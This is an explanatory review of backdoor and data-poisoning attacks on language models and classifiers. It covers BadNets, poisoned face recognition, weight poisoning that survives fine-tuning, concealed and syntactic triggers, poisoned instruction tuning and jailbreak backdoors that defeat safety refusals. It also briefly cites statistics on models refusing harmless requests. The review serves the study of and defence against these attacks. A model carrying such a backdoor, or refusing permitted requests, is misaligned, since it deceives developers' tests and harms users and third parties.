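# Backdoor attacks on language models: from wrong labels to harmful output past safety training

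## What a backdoor in a language model is

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a style of writing or some other condition the attacker chooses. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its developer intended. Researchers first showed the attack in 2017 on image classifiers, which gave the wrong label whenever a small patch appeared in the picture. A trigger can make today's chat models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Some writers call a backdoor a trojan, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) accept both terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks.

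### From raw text to a chat model

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and nudges the parameters so that this token becomes more likely. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training reduces, the loss, as

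L(θ) = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and xₜ for the token at position t. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Nobody writes rules into the model by hand. It absorbs whatever regularities in the examples bring the sum down, and nothing in the procedure separates a regularity that the developer wanted from one that somebody else slipped in.

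Developers build a chat model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it crawled from the web. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Another 50 or 100 billion tokens were then used to accustom the model to long inputs. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days and everything after them took about 9.

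A pretrained model continues text. Asked a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their remedy at OpenAI had three steps, and later pipelines still resemble it:

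- **Instruction tuning.** Contractors wrote good answers to instructions, and the model trained on these demonstrations, with about 13,000 prompts in the set.
- **A reward model.** Contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts. A second model learned from the rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The chat model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training shifted the chat model towards answers with higher scores.

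Forty contractors supplied the human judgements. The effect was large relative to the amount of data. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Olmo 3 keeps the first and last steps, though with different rewards, and puts direct preference optimisation between them. This method trains the chat model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

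Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests. It mainly produces refusals, answers in which the model declines to do what the user asked. In the instruction-tuning stage, developers mix harmful prompts paired with refusals into the ordinary examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a share of about 5% is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of such prompts. In the preference stage, the refusal becomes the chosen answer. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes an attempt to pair a refusal written by a person with the model's own response as the rejected answer. According to *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), most pipelines do safety training only after pretraining. The model therefore learns to refuse at a late stage and from comparatively few examples, when it may already have picked up the harmful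 knowledge from its corpus.

The habit is also imperfect before anyone attacks it. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) sent 200 harmful requests in English to eight open models, which complied with 0 to 13% of them. The same models refused 3 to 32% of harmless requests built on the same sentence frames in 60 languages. These refusal rates may be overstated, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

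### The planted rule

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means altering or adding training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Zhao and colleagues describe a training set with two parts. In the clean part each input x comes with a correct output y. In the poisoned part each input x′ contains the trigger and comes with y′, the target behaviour, which is whatever the attacker wants the model to do. Training then looks for parameters that make the sum of two losses small:

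L(f(x; θ), y) + L(f(x′; θ), y′)

Here f(x; θ) is the model's output. The first term falls when the model handles ordinary inputs correctly, and the second falls when it shows the target behaviour on triggered inputs. A single set of parameters can make both terms small because the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of input.

Every backdoor attack must meet both conditions in that sum, producing the target behaviour reliably on triggered inputs and normal behaviour on clean ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, assumes an attacker with both aims. It explains that normal behaviour on clean inputs helps the backdoor escape a developer's usual tests, because a test prompt reveals it only if it happens to contain the trigger. To avoid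 detection, the trigger should also be rare in normal use. A common word would set off the target behaviour in front of users who know nothing about the backdoor, and one of them would report it.

Data poisoning can also do harm without a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues list the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft took it down within a day. An attacker who has a model's weights can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data by changing the weights directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning.

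Adversarial examples and jailbreaks look similar to backdoors from the outside. An adversarial example is an input modified so that a finished model gets it wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a finished model past its restrictions, for example by wrapping a harmful request in fiction. Both attacks leave the weights alone, and the attacker has to search, at the time of use, for a weakness that training left by accident. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the weakness beforehand and doesn't need to search for one later. If a copy of the model that never saw the poisoned data is available, one can tell the attacks apart by trying the same input on it. A jailbreak may well work on that copy too, but a backdoor trigger should have no effect.

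The literature does not always follow this distinction. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists the examples in a user's prompt as one place where a backdoor can enter, and Zhao and colleagues include a class of attacks without fine-tuning. Such attacks can imitate the effect of a backdoor, but they do not change the model, so the effect ends when the prompt is removed. They fit better with jailbreaks and other manipulations of the input.

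### Who could plant one

An attacker who supplies the model's weights has the most freedom, because they control the whole training process and can use as many poisoned examples as the attack needs. Many organisations download an open model and adapt it. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoored models offered for download and poisoned public datasets as the two routes that attackers commonly exploit. However, a customer who downloads a backdoored model will probably train it further and may unknowingly weaken the backdoor.

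A contributor of fine-tuning data controls only some of the examples. Developers often buy this data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues think an attacker could join one, though they add that there is less research on whether this is feasible than on whether attackers can poison web data. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets, so each example has more influence.

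Preference annotators judge which of several answers is better, rather than writing answers for the model to copy. If the developer trains a reward model on these judgements, a dishonest annotator has to corrupt the chat model indirectly, through the reward model. The first jailbreak backdoor, in late 2023, worked this way. Direct preference optimisation trains the chat model on the preferences themselves, without a reward model. Souly and colleagues cite a benchmark by Fu and colleagues that found backdoor attacks feasible there too. How much of the data one annotator could corrupt depends on the size of the workforce. If the forty contractors at OpenAI had divided the ranking evenly, each would have handled about 825 of the 33,000 prompts.

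The attacker could also be anyone who can edit a public web page. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical open pretraining corpus. Vassilev and colleagues note that some datasets are just lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a listed domain and change its content. Dataset publishers can prevent this by issuing a cryptographic fingerprint of each page, which downloaders check against their copy. An attacker who edits web pages needs no access to the developer, but the poisoned text has to get through the developer's filters, and its effect has to outlast instruction tuning and safety training.

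### Measuring a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and the poison count is the number of them. As a training set grows, the same count becomes a lower rate. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens, into the training data of models of several sizes. These made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. Earlier studies of pretraining had fixed the rate, one of them at 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3 would take roughly 3.5 million documents as long as those Souly and colleagues used. An attacker has to write and place the documents, so the count is the better measure of effort, and it matters a good deal whether an attack's success depends on the count or the rate.

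Two more measures describe the result. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour:

attack success rate = triggered inputs with the target behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs

Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves correctly on inputs without the trigger. A jailbreak backdoor is one whose trigger makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. For this kind of backdoor, the correct behaviour on a harmful request without the trigger is to refuse.

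Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests, and it complies with 8. The tester then adds the trigger to the same 100 requests, and the model complies with 90. The attack success rate is 90%, and clean accuracy on these requests, the share the model refuses without the trigger, is 92%.

The evidence for a backdoor is the difference between the two figures. Of the 90 requests that the model answered with the trigger, it answered at most 8 without it, so at least 82 changed from refusal to compliance. With 100 requests, the sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way on the 90 and about 5 on the 8, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Neither figure would show a backdoor by itself. A model that had never had safety training might comply with 90 of the requests with or without the trigger, and its attack success rate would also be 90%. The 8 alone could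 describe an ordinary model, since it is within the range that Neuwinger and colleagues measured on open models that nobody is known to have poisoned.

A careful tester would still compare the poisoned model with the unpoisoned copy. If, without the trigger, the poisoned model complied with 8 harmful requests in 100 and the unpoisoned copy with only 1, the poisoning would have damaged refusals in general, and the attack would be easier to notice. If adding the trigger made the unpoisoned copy comply too, the supposed trigger would be a jailbreak. Clean accuracy should also cover harmless requests, because a model that refused everything without the trigger would score 100% on the harmful ones and be useless. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a lookalike of the trigger on which the model still behaves normally. A low value means the planted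 rule is broader than the attacker intended.

Research on jailbreaks also uses the term "attack success rate", but without involving a trigger. Neuwinger and colleagues define it as the share of harmful prompts that the model answers. By that definition, the 8% in the example would also be an attack success rate.

### What the trigger breaks

The target behaviours have changed along with the models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces them from image labels to text labels and then to the output of generative models. We can order these behaviours by what they break.

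The simplest backdoors make a classifier output a label the attacker has chosen whenever the trigger appears. For example, the classifier might label a hostile review as favourable or an abusive comment as acceptable. It can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so the damage is limited and successful attacks are easy to count.

An attacker can try to make the output of a text-generating model useless. The 250 poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, a denial of service that the victim would notice at once. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model, and took an increase of more than 50 as a sign of visibly degraded text.

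An attack that slants the output is harder to notice. The text stays fluent and on the subject but leans the way the attacker wants, for instance against a person or a product. The trigger can be the name of that person or product, so ordinary users set it off without knowing. A single slanted answer looks like an opinion, and the pattern shows only when someone compares many answers with and without the trigger. Code with a planted security hole is hard to classify. It may run as requested, so it isn't useless like gibberish, and like slanted text, it looks like good work while serving the attacker.

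The last target is the model's refusal of harmful requests. Vassilev and colleagues class attacks with this aim as misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around limits set by the system's owner. Here the person who types the trigger usually knows what it does, and the harm falls on third parties. The target behaviour is also much more general than a label or gibberish, since the model has to give a different, fitting answer to each request. That makes success harder to score. Souly and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, classify the answers as compliance or refusal, so any mistakes it made affected the attack success rate.

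## 2017 to 2022: triggers that make classifiers give the wrong label

By 2017, a good image classifier could take weeks to train on many graphics processors, and few organisations owned that much hardware. Many sent their data and network design to a cloud provider, which returned the trained weights. Others downloaded an already trained network and adapted it to their own task. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked what a dishonest supplier could hide in either kind of network. To show the demand for rented hardware, they note that the price of a 16-processor machine at Amazon rose to its ceiling of $144 an hour two days before the deadline of the largest machine-learning conference.

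A customer who outsources training can keep back some labelled images, test the returned network on them and reject it if the accuracy is too low. The customer also fixes the network's design in advance. This rules out the most obvious way to cheat, attaching a second network that looks for the trigger and overrides the normal answer. Gu and colleagues therefore had to find out whether one network, with no extra parts, could hold both the normal behaviour and the hidden rule.

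### Digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. A network trained without the backdoor got 99.5% of them right. The trigger was one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image, so none could set off the backdoor by accident. They added copies of training images with the trigger and the attacker's chosen labels to the training set, then retrained the network. In some runs they also had to adjust the training settings, which a supplier in charge of the training can do.

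In one series of experiments, Gu and colleagues tried to make a network label triggered images of one digit as another digit, and they tested all 90 possible pairs. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and sometimes slightly lower. At most 0.09% of the triggered images did not get the attacker's label. A separate experiment aimed to shift the label of every triggered digit up by one, so that a 3 would be labelled as a 4. This is harder because the network has to recognise the digit before it can give the required wrong label. The network still gave the attacker's label to over 99% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honest network.

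A customer who tested only clean images would have accepted all of these networks. Gu and colleagues stress that the attack worked even at a poisoning rate of 10%, but that is still heavy poisoning, and later attacks worked at far lower rates.

The road-sign experiments were closer to a real danger. The network had to find signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings, using a US dataset of 8,612 images. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the backdoored network classified 90.3 to 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1 to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor.

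The attack had a weakness that doesn't show in those averages. With the bomb sticker as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, while accuracy on the other two kinds of sign hardly changed. A customer who checked each kind separately might have become suspicious. But they would have had no backdoor-free network to compare with, and could have assumed that speed-limit signs were just hard to classify.

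Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger can work outside edited images, but one photograph is weak evidence about driving, where a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles.

In another version, the attacker wanted signs with a sticker to get a random wrong label. The backdoored network classified 1.3% of these signs correctly. The network without a backdoor classified 82.0% of them correctly, compared with 90.0% of clean signs, so the sticker alone lowers accuracy a little. Inside the backdoored network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present, and these neurons mattered in their last experiment.

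### A backdoor that outlasts retraining

To test whether retraining would remove the backdoor, Gu and colleagues acted as a user who downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish road signs. The network's convolutional layers detect shapes and patches of colour, and its fully connected layers turn these features into a label. Following common practice, they kept the convolutional layers unchanged and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images, which fall into five categories instead of three. For comparison, they retrained a US network without the backdoor in the same way.

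| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From a strengthened backdoored network | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the honest network's by 2.5, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11 points. *BadNets* reports a 25% drop in its abstract, but that figure is for the strengthened version in the last row, where the attacker amplified the signals reaching the trigger-detecting neurons before handing over the network. This version scored 25 points below the honest network on triggered signs. Gu and colleagues say the change reduced clean accuracy by 3%, although their results give 4.4 points relative to the honest network. Stronger amplification further lowered accuracy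 on both clean and triggered signs.

This was the first evidence that a backdoor can outlast later training. The test favored the attacker, because the neurons that detected the trigger were in the last convolutional layer, which the user never retrained. Even so, the backdoor lost much of its effect in the Swedish network. The US network used in this test gave signs with a sticker a random wrong label and classified only 1.3% of them correctly, while the Swedish network classified most of them correctly.

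Gu and colleagues then looked at where people got their networks. The most popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki listing 39 models. An attacker could have edited the wiki to link to their own file. Users can check a download against a published hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, but 22 of the pages linked from the wiki gave no hash. One popular model did not match its hash, probably because someone had updated the model and forgotten to record the change. None of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

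### Poisoning without control of the training

The supplier in *BadNets* can do anything to the network before delivery. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a much weaker attacker, who can only add a few images to the training set, perhaps as a member of the team that collects the data. This attacker does not know the network's design, cannot see the other training images and cannot influence how the training runs. The target is a face-recognition system that controls access to a building, and the attacker wants it to misidentify them as an employee who is allowed to enter.

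Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target's name with a confidence above 85%. In the attack that needed the fewest poisoned examples, the trigger was a single photograph. They added five slightly noisy copies of it to the training set under another person's name. In all ten repetitions, each with a different photograph, the trained network gave that name to the photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned network. The backdoor works only for one face in one pose, so this is closer to memorising a picture than to learning a rule.

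A pair of glasses is a more useful trigger because anybody can wear it. Chen and colleagues pasted the same sunglasses onto 57 faces and labelled them all with the target's name. The trained network identified around 90% of other faces wearing these sunglasses as the target, and different glasses had no such effect. When the researchers made the glasses in the training images so faint that a person would probably overlook them, 57 images were still enough for the purple sunglasses. With large black-framed reading glasses, 57 images gave a success rate of only 7.25%, and the researchers needed 577 to pass 90% with every pair they tried. They suspect the network learned the sunglasses more easily because sunglasses cover more of the face.

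The 57 poisoned images make up about 0.01% of the whole dataset. But the dataset has about 470 images per person on average, so they would make up roughly a tenth of the images labeled with the target's name. For a classifier with many labels, the overall poisoning rate therefore understates how much of the relevant data the attacker controls.

Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends wearing real glasses from five angles. For the attack to work, they had to mix real photographs with edited ones in the poisoned data. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for two of the friends to pass as the target in every photograph, but even 200 were not enough for the other three. An attack that depends on a particular face and camera angle can therefore fail in ways that the edited images do not show.

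A further test reversed the Swedish road sign case. The user started with a clean pretrained network and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. The five-copy attack still worked every time, but the sunglasses attack needed 230 poisoned images instead of 57 to succeed more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues also tried removing the 5% of training images furthest from the average image, but this removed none of the poisoned ones.

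### From pixels to sentences

Extra words in a text are easier for a reader to notice than a bright pixel in the corner of an image, and they may break the sentence around them. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) chose a trigger that would look harmless, an ordinary sentence about having watched a film. They attacked a sentiment classifier, which labels film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text word by word and carries a memory of earlier words forward.

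They trained it on 10,000 reviews, half of them positive. To poison the data, they inserted the trigger sentence at random places in some negative reviews and changed the labels to positive. Like Chen and colleagues, they assumed an attacker who can alter part of the data but knows nothing about the model. They tested 300 triggered reviews and averaged the results over five runs. With 100 poisoned reviews, or 1% of the data, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time with a 15-word trigger, 90.3% with a 10-word trigger and 82.0% with a 5-word trigger. When at least 2% of the data was poisoned, all three triggers succeeded more than 96% of the time. At the 1% rate, clean accuracy with the longest trigger was 84.4%, against 84.5% without poisoning.

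Dai and Chen did not correct their success rates for the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Their unpoisoned classifier got 15.5% of clean reviews wrong, so it would have called some of the triggered negative reviews positive too, but they do not report how many. If its mistakes fell evenly on positive and negative reviews, the backdoor would account for about 80 percentage points of the 95.5% success rate, which is still a strong effect from 100 reviews.

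### Poisoned weights that survive fine-tuning

By 2020, most people built a text classifier by downloading a pretrained language model, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples of their own task. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned copy of such a model. This resembles the Swedish road sign attack, except that the user's fine-tuning changes all the weights, so it could overwrite the backdoor anywhere in the network.

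Kurita and colleagues explain with a short calculation why fine-tuning tends to weaken a backdoor. Let L_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when triggered inputs get the attacker's label, and let L_FT be the loss that the user's fine-tuning reduces. After one small step of fine-tuning, the poisoning loss changes by approximately

−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

where η is the learning rate, the size of the step, and each ∇ stands for a gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and the step that helps the user also strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the poisoning loss goes up and the backdoor fades. The attacker cannot control the user's training. They can, however, look beforehand for weights at which the two gradients do not conflict, and Kurita and colleagues did this by penalising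 conflicts while they planted the backdoor.

Their strongest attack also used meaningless combinations of letters that almost never occur in ordinary text as triggers. Kurita and colleagues gave these triggers an internal representation similar to that of words typical of the target label. The user's fine-tuning left that representation nearly unchanged, because fine-tuning mostly adjusts how a model represents the words in the user's data.

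They tried the attack on classifiers for sentiment, abusive language and spam. The trigger was meant to make the sentiment classifier label a negative review as positive, and to get abusive messages and spam past the other two. In some experiments the attacker had the user's own dataset, and in others only similar data, such as reviews from a different website. The table gives the success rate of the strongest version of the attack. "Harsher fine-tuning" means a learning rate two and a half times as high and batches a quarter of the size.

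| Task and attacker's data | Usual fine-tuning | Harsher fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, user's dataset | 100% | 63.1% |
| Sentiment, similar data | 100% | 50.0 to 55.8% |
| Abusive language, user's dataset | 100% | 100% |
| Abusive language, similar data | 96.7 to 100% | 81.7 to 91.3% |
| Spam, user's dataset | 57.8% | not reported |
| Spam, similar data | 60.5% | not reported |

After the usual fine-tuning, an unpoisoned model made the same mistakes on only 4.2% of triggered sentiment inputs, 7.3% of triggered abusive inputs and 0.4% of triggered spam, so chance errors explain little of the figures in the middle column. When the attacker had the user's dataset, the poisoned model's accuracy on clean sentiment inputs was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for the unpoisoned model.

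Preparing the attack for fine-tuning helped mainly when conditions were difficult. Simply training BERT on poisoned data had a 100% success rate on sentiment classification in most cases, but only 14.5% when the attacker had to use film reviews from another source. The strongest version of the prepared attack still reached 100% in that case.

The attack worked least well on spam. Kurita and colleagues think a few odd strings cannot outweigh the strong signs of spam in these messages, such as repeated talk of getting rich quickly. The 60.5% in the last row would not have helped an attacker much, because the filter's score on clean messages fell from 99.0 to 68.8 out of 100, and a user would have noticed. The harsher fine-tuning might also serve as a defence, though it lowered the clean accuracy of an unpoisoned sentiment model from 92.9% to 90.9%. With spam, any increase in the learning rate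 made training unstable.

These results are better evidence for persistence than the Swedish road sign experiment, because fine-tuning changed the whole model and the trigger still produced the attacker's chosen label. However, the attacker knew what task the user would fine-tune the model for and prepared it for that task, and fine-tuning BERT to sort reviews is a modest amount of further training. From 2024, researchers took up the harder question of whether a backdoor survives safety training, which is intended to remove bad behaviour.

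In a last variation, Kurita and colleagues replaced the meaningless strings with the names of five technology companies. The model gave a positive label to every negative review that mentioned one of them, and its accuracy on clean data was 92%. The attacker no longer has to add anything to the text, and a company could plant such a backdoor to make public opinion of it look better than it is.

### Poisoned examples that hide the trigger

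An analyst who notices that the classifier labels everything about one film as positive can search the training data for the film's title and delete the poisoned examples that contain it. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attacker could prevent this by using poisoned examples that don't contain the trigger phrase.

Wallace and colleagues began with mislabelled sentences that contained the trigger phrase. A search procedure then replaced one token at a time, favouring replacements that seemed likely to push a newly trained model towards the same mistake. They estimated this effect using a group of models they had trained themselves. The search continued until none of the phrase's tokens remained. The attacker in this experiment never sees the victim model's weights. Wallace and colleagues tested the examples on new models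 trained from different random starting points, but with the same design as those used in the search.

Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with 67,439 training examples. They tested it on 100 negative sentences, replacing whatever each sentence criticised with the trigger phrase, the title of a James Bond film. After training with 50 concealed poisoned examples, the classifier called 49% of these sentences positive. With 50 examples that openly contained the title, it called all 100 sentences positive. Accuracy on clean text fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8%. The 50 examples made up only about 0.07% of the training data, far below the 1% that Dai and Chen needed for their best-known result.

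A search for the trigger phrase does not find the concealed examples, but they read badly. Wallace and colleagues ranked the training sentences by how improbable they were under a language model. A reviewer would have found 18 of the 50 poisoned examples in the first 622 sentences, about 9% of the training set. Many unpoisoned sentences in film reviews are just as odd. Ranking by similarity to the misclassified test sentences worked better and uncovered 42 of the 50, but the reviewer would have had to read 1,555 sentences and already know the trigger phrase.

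They also found that the model learned the ordinary task sooner than the backdoor. Clean accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while the success rate of the openly poisoned examples kept climbing. A developer can therefore weaken a backdoor by stopping training early, though the model will be somewhat less accurate. But a developer who is unaware of the attack can't measure its success rate, so it is hard to know when to stop.

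### Sentence structure as a trigger

The triggers used by Dai and Chen and by Kurita and colleagues are pieces of text that a filter could find and remove. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) argued in *Hidden Killer* that almost all earlier attacks on text shared this weakness, and proposed using the grammatical structure of a sentence as the trigger instead. A paraphrasing model rewrites the input in an uncommon structure, such as one that starts with a subordinate clause, while roughly preserving its meaning. The poisoned training examples are ordinary sentences rewritten this way and given the attacker's label. A filter that looks for suspicious words misses the trigger because the structure can be used with any words.

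Later researchers have repeated the attack many times, usually to test a defence. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), for example, ran several variants of it on BERT. A related attack rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that this attack succeeds more than 90% of the time and withstands defences that look for unlikely words.

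A high success rate is harder to interpret when the trigger rewrites a whole sentence than when it is a rare string of letters, because the rewriting can confuse even an unpoisoned classifier. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) therefore subtracts the success rate on an unpoisoned model from the success rate on the poisoned one. For the style attack on a hate-speech dataset, the difference was about 1%, so the poisoning had almost no effect. The paper does not treat that case as a backdoor.

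Many of these experiments also poisoned a large share of the examples. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still uses the syntactic attack and a text version of *BadNets* as test cases, and poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class. A defence that works at this rate has been tested against a strong backdoor, but not necessarily against one made with the small number of examples that a real attacker could place.

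### The first attacks on generated text

A few researchers were already attacking models that produce text. Dai and Chen mention 2018 work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on a model that suggests the next word as a user types. When the user typed the beginning of a sentence chosen by the attacker, the model suggested the attacker's word to finish it. Although the output was text, the attack had a single target word, much like the target label in an attack on a classifier.

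In the same study as their film-review experiments, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negatively whenever the text began with the iPhone's name. They generated 100 continuations and judged the tone of each by hand. It took at least 50 poisoned examples to make the model write negative sentences, even when those examples openly contained the name. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative.

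Wallace and colleagues also attacked a German-to-English translation model with 160,239 training examples. They wanted it to translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee", and they counted the attack as successful only if those exact words appeared. With more than 30 poisoned examples that contained the German phrase, the model made the mistake in all 36 test sentences. With concealed examples, it did so more than 40% of the time, but this took up to 150 examples, including repeated copies. They also had to relax their rule for concealed examples and let them include the phrase's word for coffee.

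They had expected translation to be the hardest task to attack, because the original text largely determines the words of the translation. With openly poisoned examples, translation was easier to attack than the language model. The language model's freer output gave the attacker more possible targets but also made them harder to reach. A likely reason is that the mistranslation is one fixed phrase, which the model can learn to swap in, whereas a negative tone has to be expressed differently in each continuation.

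Researchers also attacked question-answering systems in this period, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) surveys this wider literature. Many such systems at the time answered by selecting a few words from a passage supplied with the question instead of writing their own answer, so a backdoor could do little more than make them select the wrong words.

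All of these attacks aimed to cause errors or slanted output, because the models' developers had not trained them to refuse harmful requests. A sentiment classifier labels every text, even an abusive one. A translation model translates whatever sentence it receives, and the Reddit model had learned only to write the next comment. In 2023, researchers began to poison instruction-tuned models, which handle many tasks, and refusals became a target once those models had safety training.

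## 2023: poisoned instruction data and general-purpose models

Earlier text attacks each targeted a task the attacker knew, such as classifying film reviews or translating from German. With an instruction-tuned model, the attacker cannot know which of hundreds of tasks a user will request. But such a model also applies what it has learned to tasks outside its training data, so a backdoor might spread to them in the same way.

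Instruction tuning also gave outsiders a way to add to the training data. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that FLAN-PaLM used over a thousand open datasets, and that OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts its users had submitted. The maintainers of some academic collections encourage anyone to contribute.

### One phrase across many tasks

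Wan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a few dozen to a few hundred examples to the instruction data but cannot see the model's weights or otherwise influence its training. The attacker chooses a phrase and wants the model to judge any text that contains it as positive, whatever the task. A positive judgement means that a review is favourable or that a comment contains no insults or threats.

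They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on ten datasets, half about sentiment and half about abusive comments, and put poisoned examples into five of the ten. Then they tested the model on 13 datasets it had never seen, covering product reviews, tweets, threats, insults and hate speech. They used only negative texts, replaced names with the trigger phrase "James Bond", and counted how often the model labeled the texts positive.

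The experiment had two versions. In the wrong-label version, the attacker could label a negative text positive, which would work on a developer who collects user data without reading it. In the correct-label version, every poisoned example was a positive text with a positive label, so checking the labels or labelling the texts again would not stop the attack.

After training on 100 poisoned examples with wrong labels, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the texts containing the trigger. More examples brought the rate close to 100%, with some variation between training runs. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, the rate was 55.6% for 100 examples, 71.6% for 200 and 77.6% for 400, and this version of the attack needed at least 100 examples to work well. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

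The attack worked with other phrases too, and the model came to treat even "this talentless actor" as praise. When Wan and colleagues reversed the attack to make "James Bond" negative, the model misclassified 81% of the test texts.

The 100 poisoned examples made up roughly 2% of the training data, because each of the ten datasets contributed only about 500 examples. That is a higher rate than the 1% Dai and Chen had needed for their film reviews. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether 100 examples would be enough in a collection of realistic size.

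The exact rates also deserve some caution. Wan and colleagues used a scoring method to pick their poisoned examples and compared it with random selection. Random wrong-label examples misled the model on 83.8% of unseen sentiment texts but only 37.7% of unseen abuse texts. Examples picked by score misled it on 69.2% and 70.7%, so their effect was more even across the two tasks. Both figures are well below the 92.8% that the paper reports elsewhere for the same number of examples, and it does not explain the difference.

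### Useless output

All 13 test datasets resembled something in the training data. In a more ambitious experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the phrase appeared. They used 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks, with the test tasks drawn from categories absent from the training data, such as writing titles or rewording questions.

The most effective poisoned examples gave the trigger phrase as the answer. They lowered the model's score on triggered inputs by 39.3 points on average, compared with 20.0 for examples with a random word as the answer. An unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points on triggered inputs, partly because putting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong. On inputs without the phrase, the poisoned model did slightly better than the unpoisoned one.

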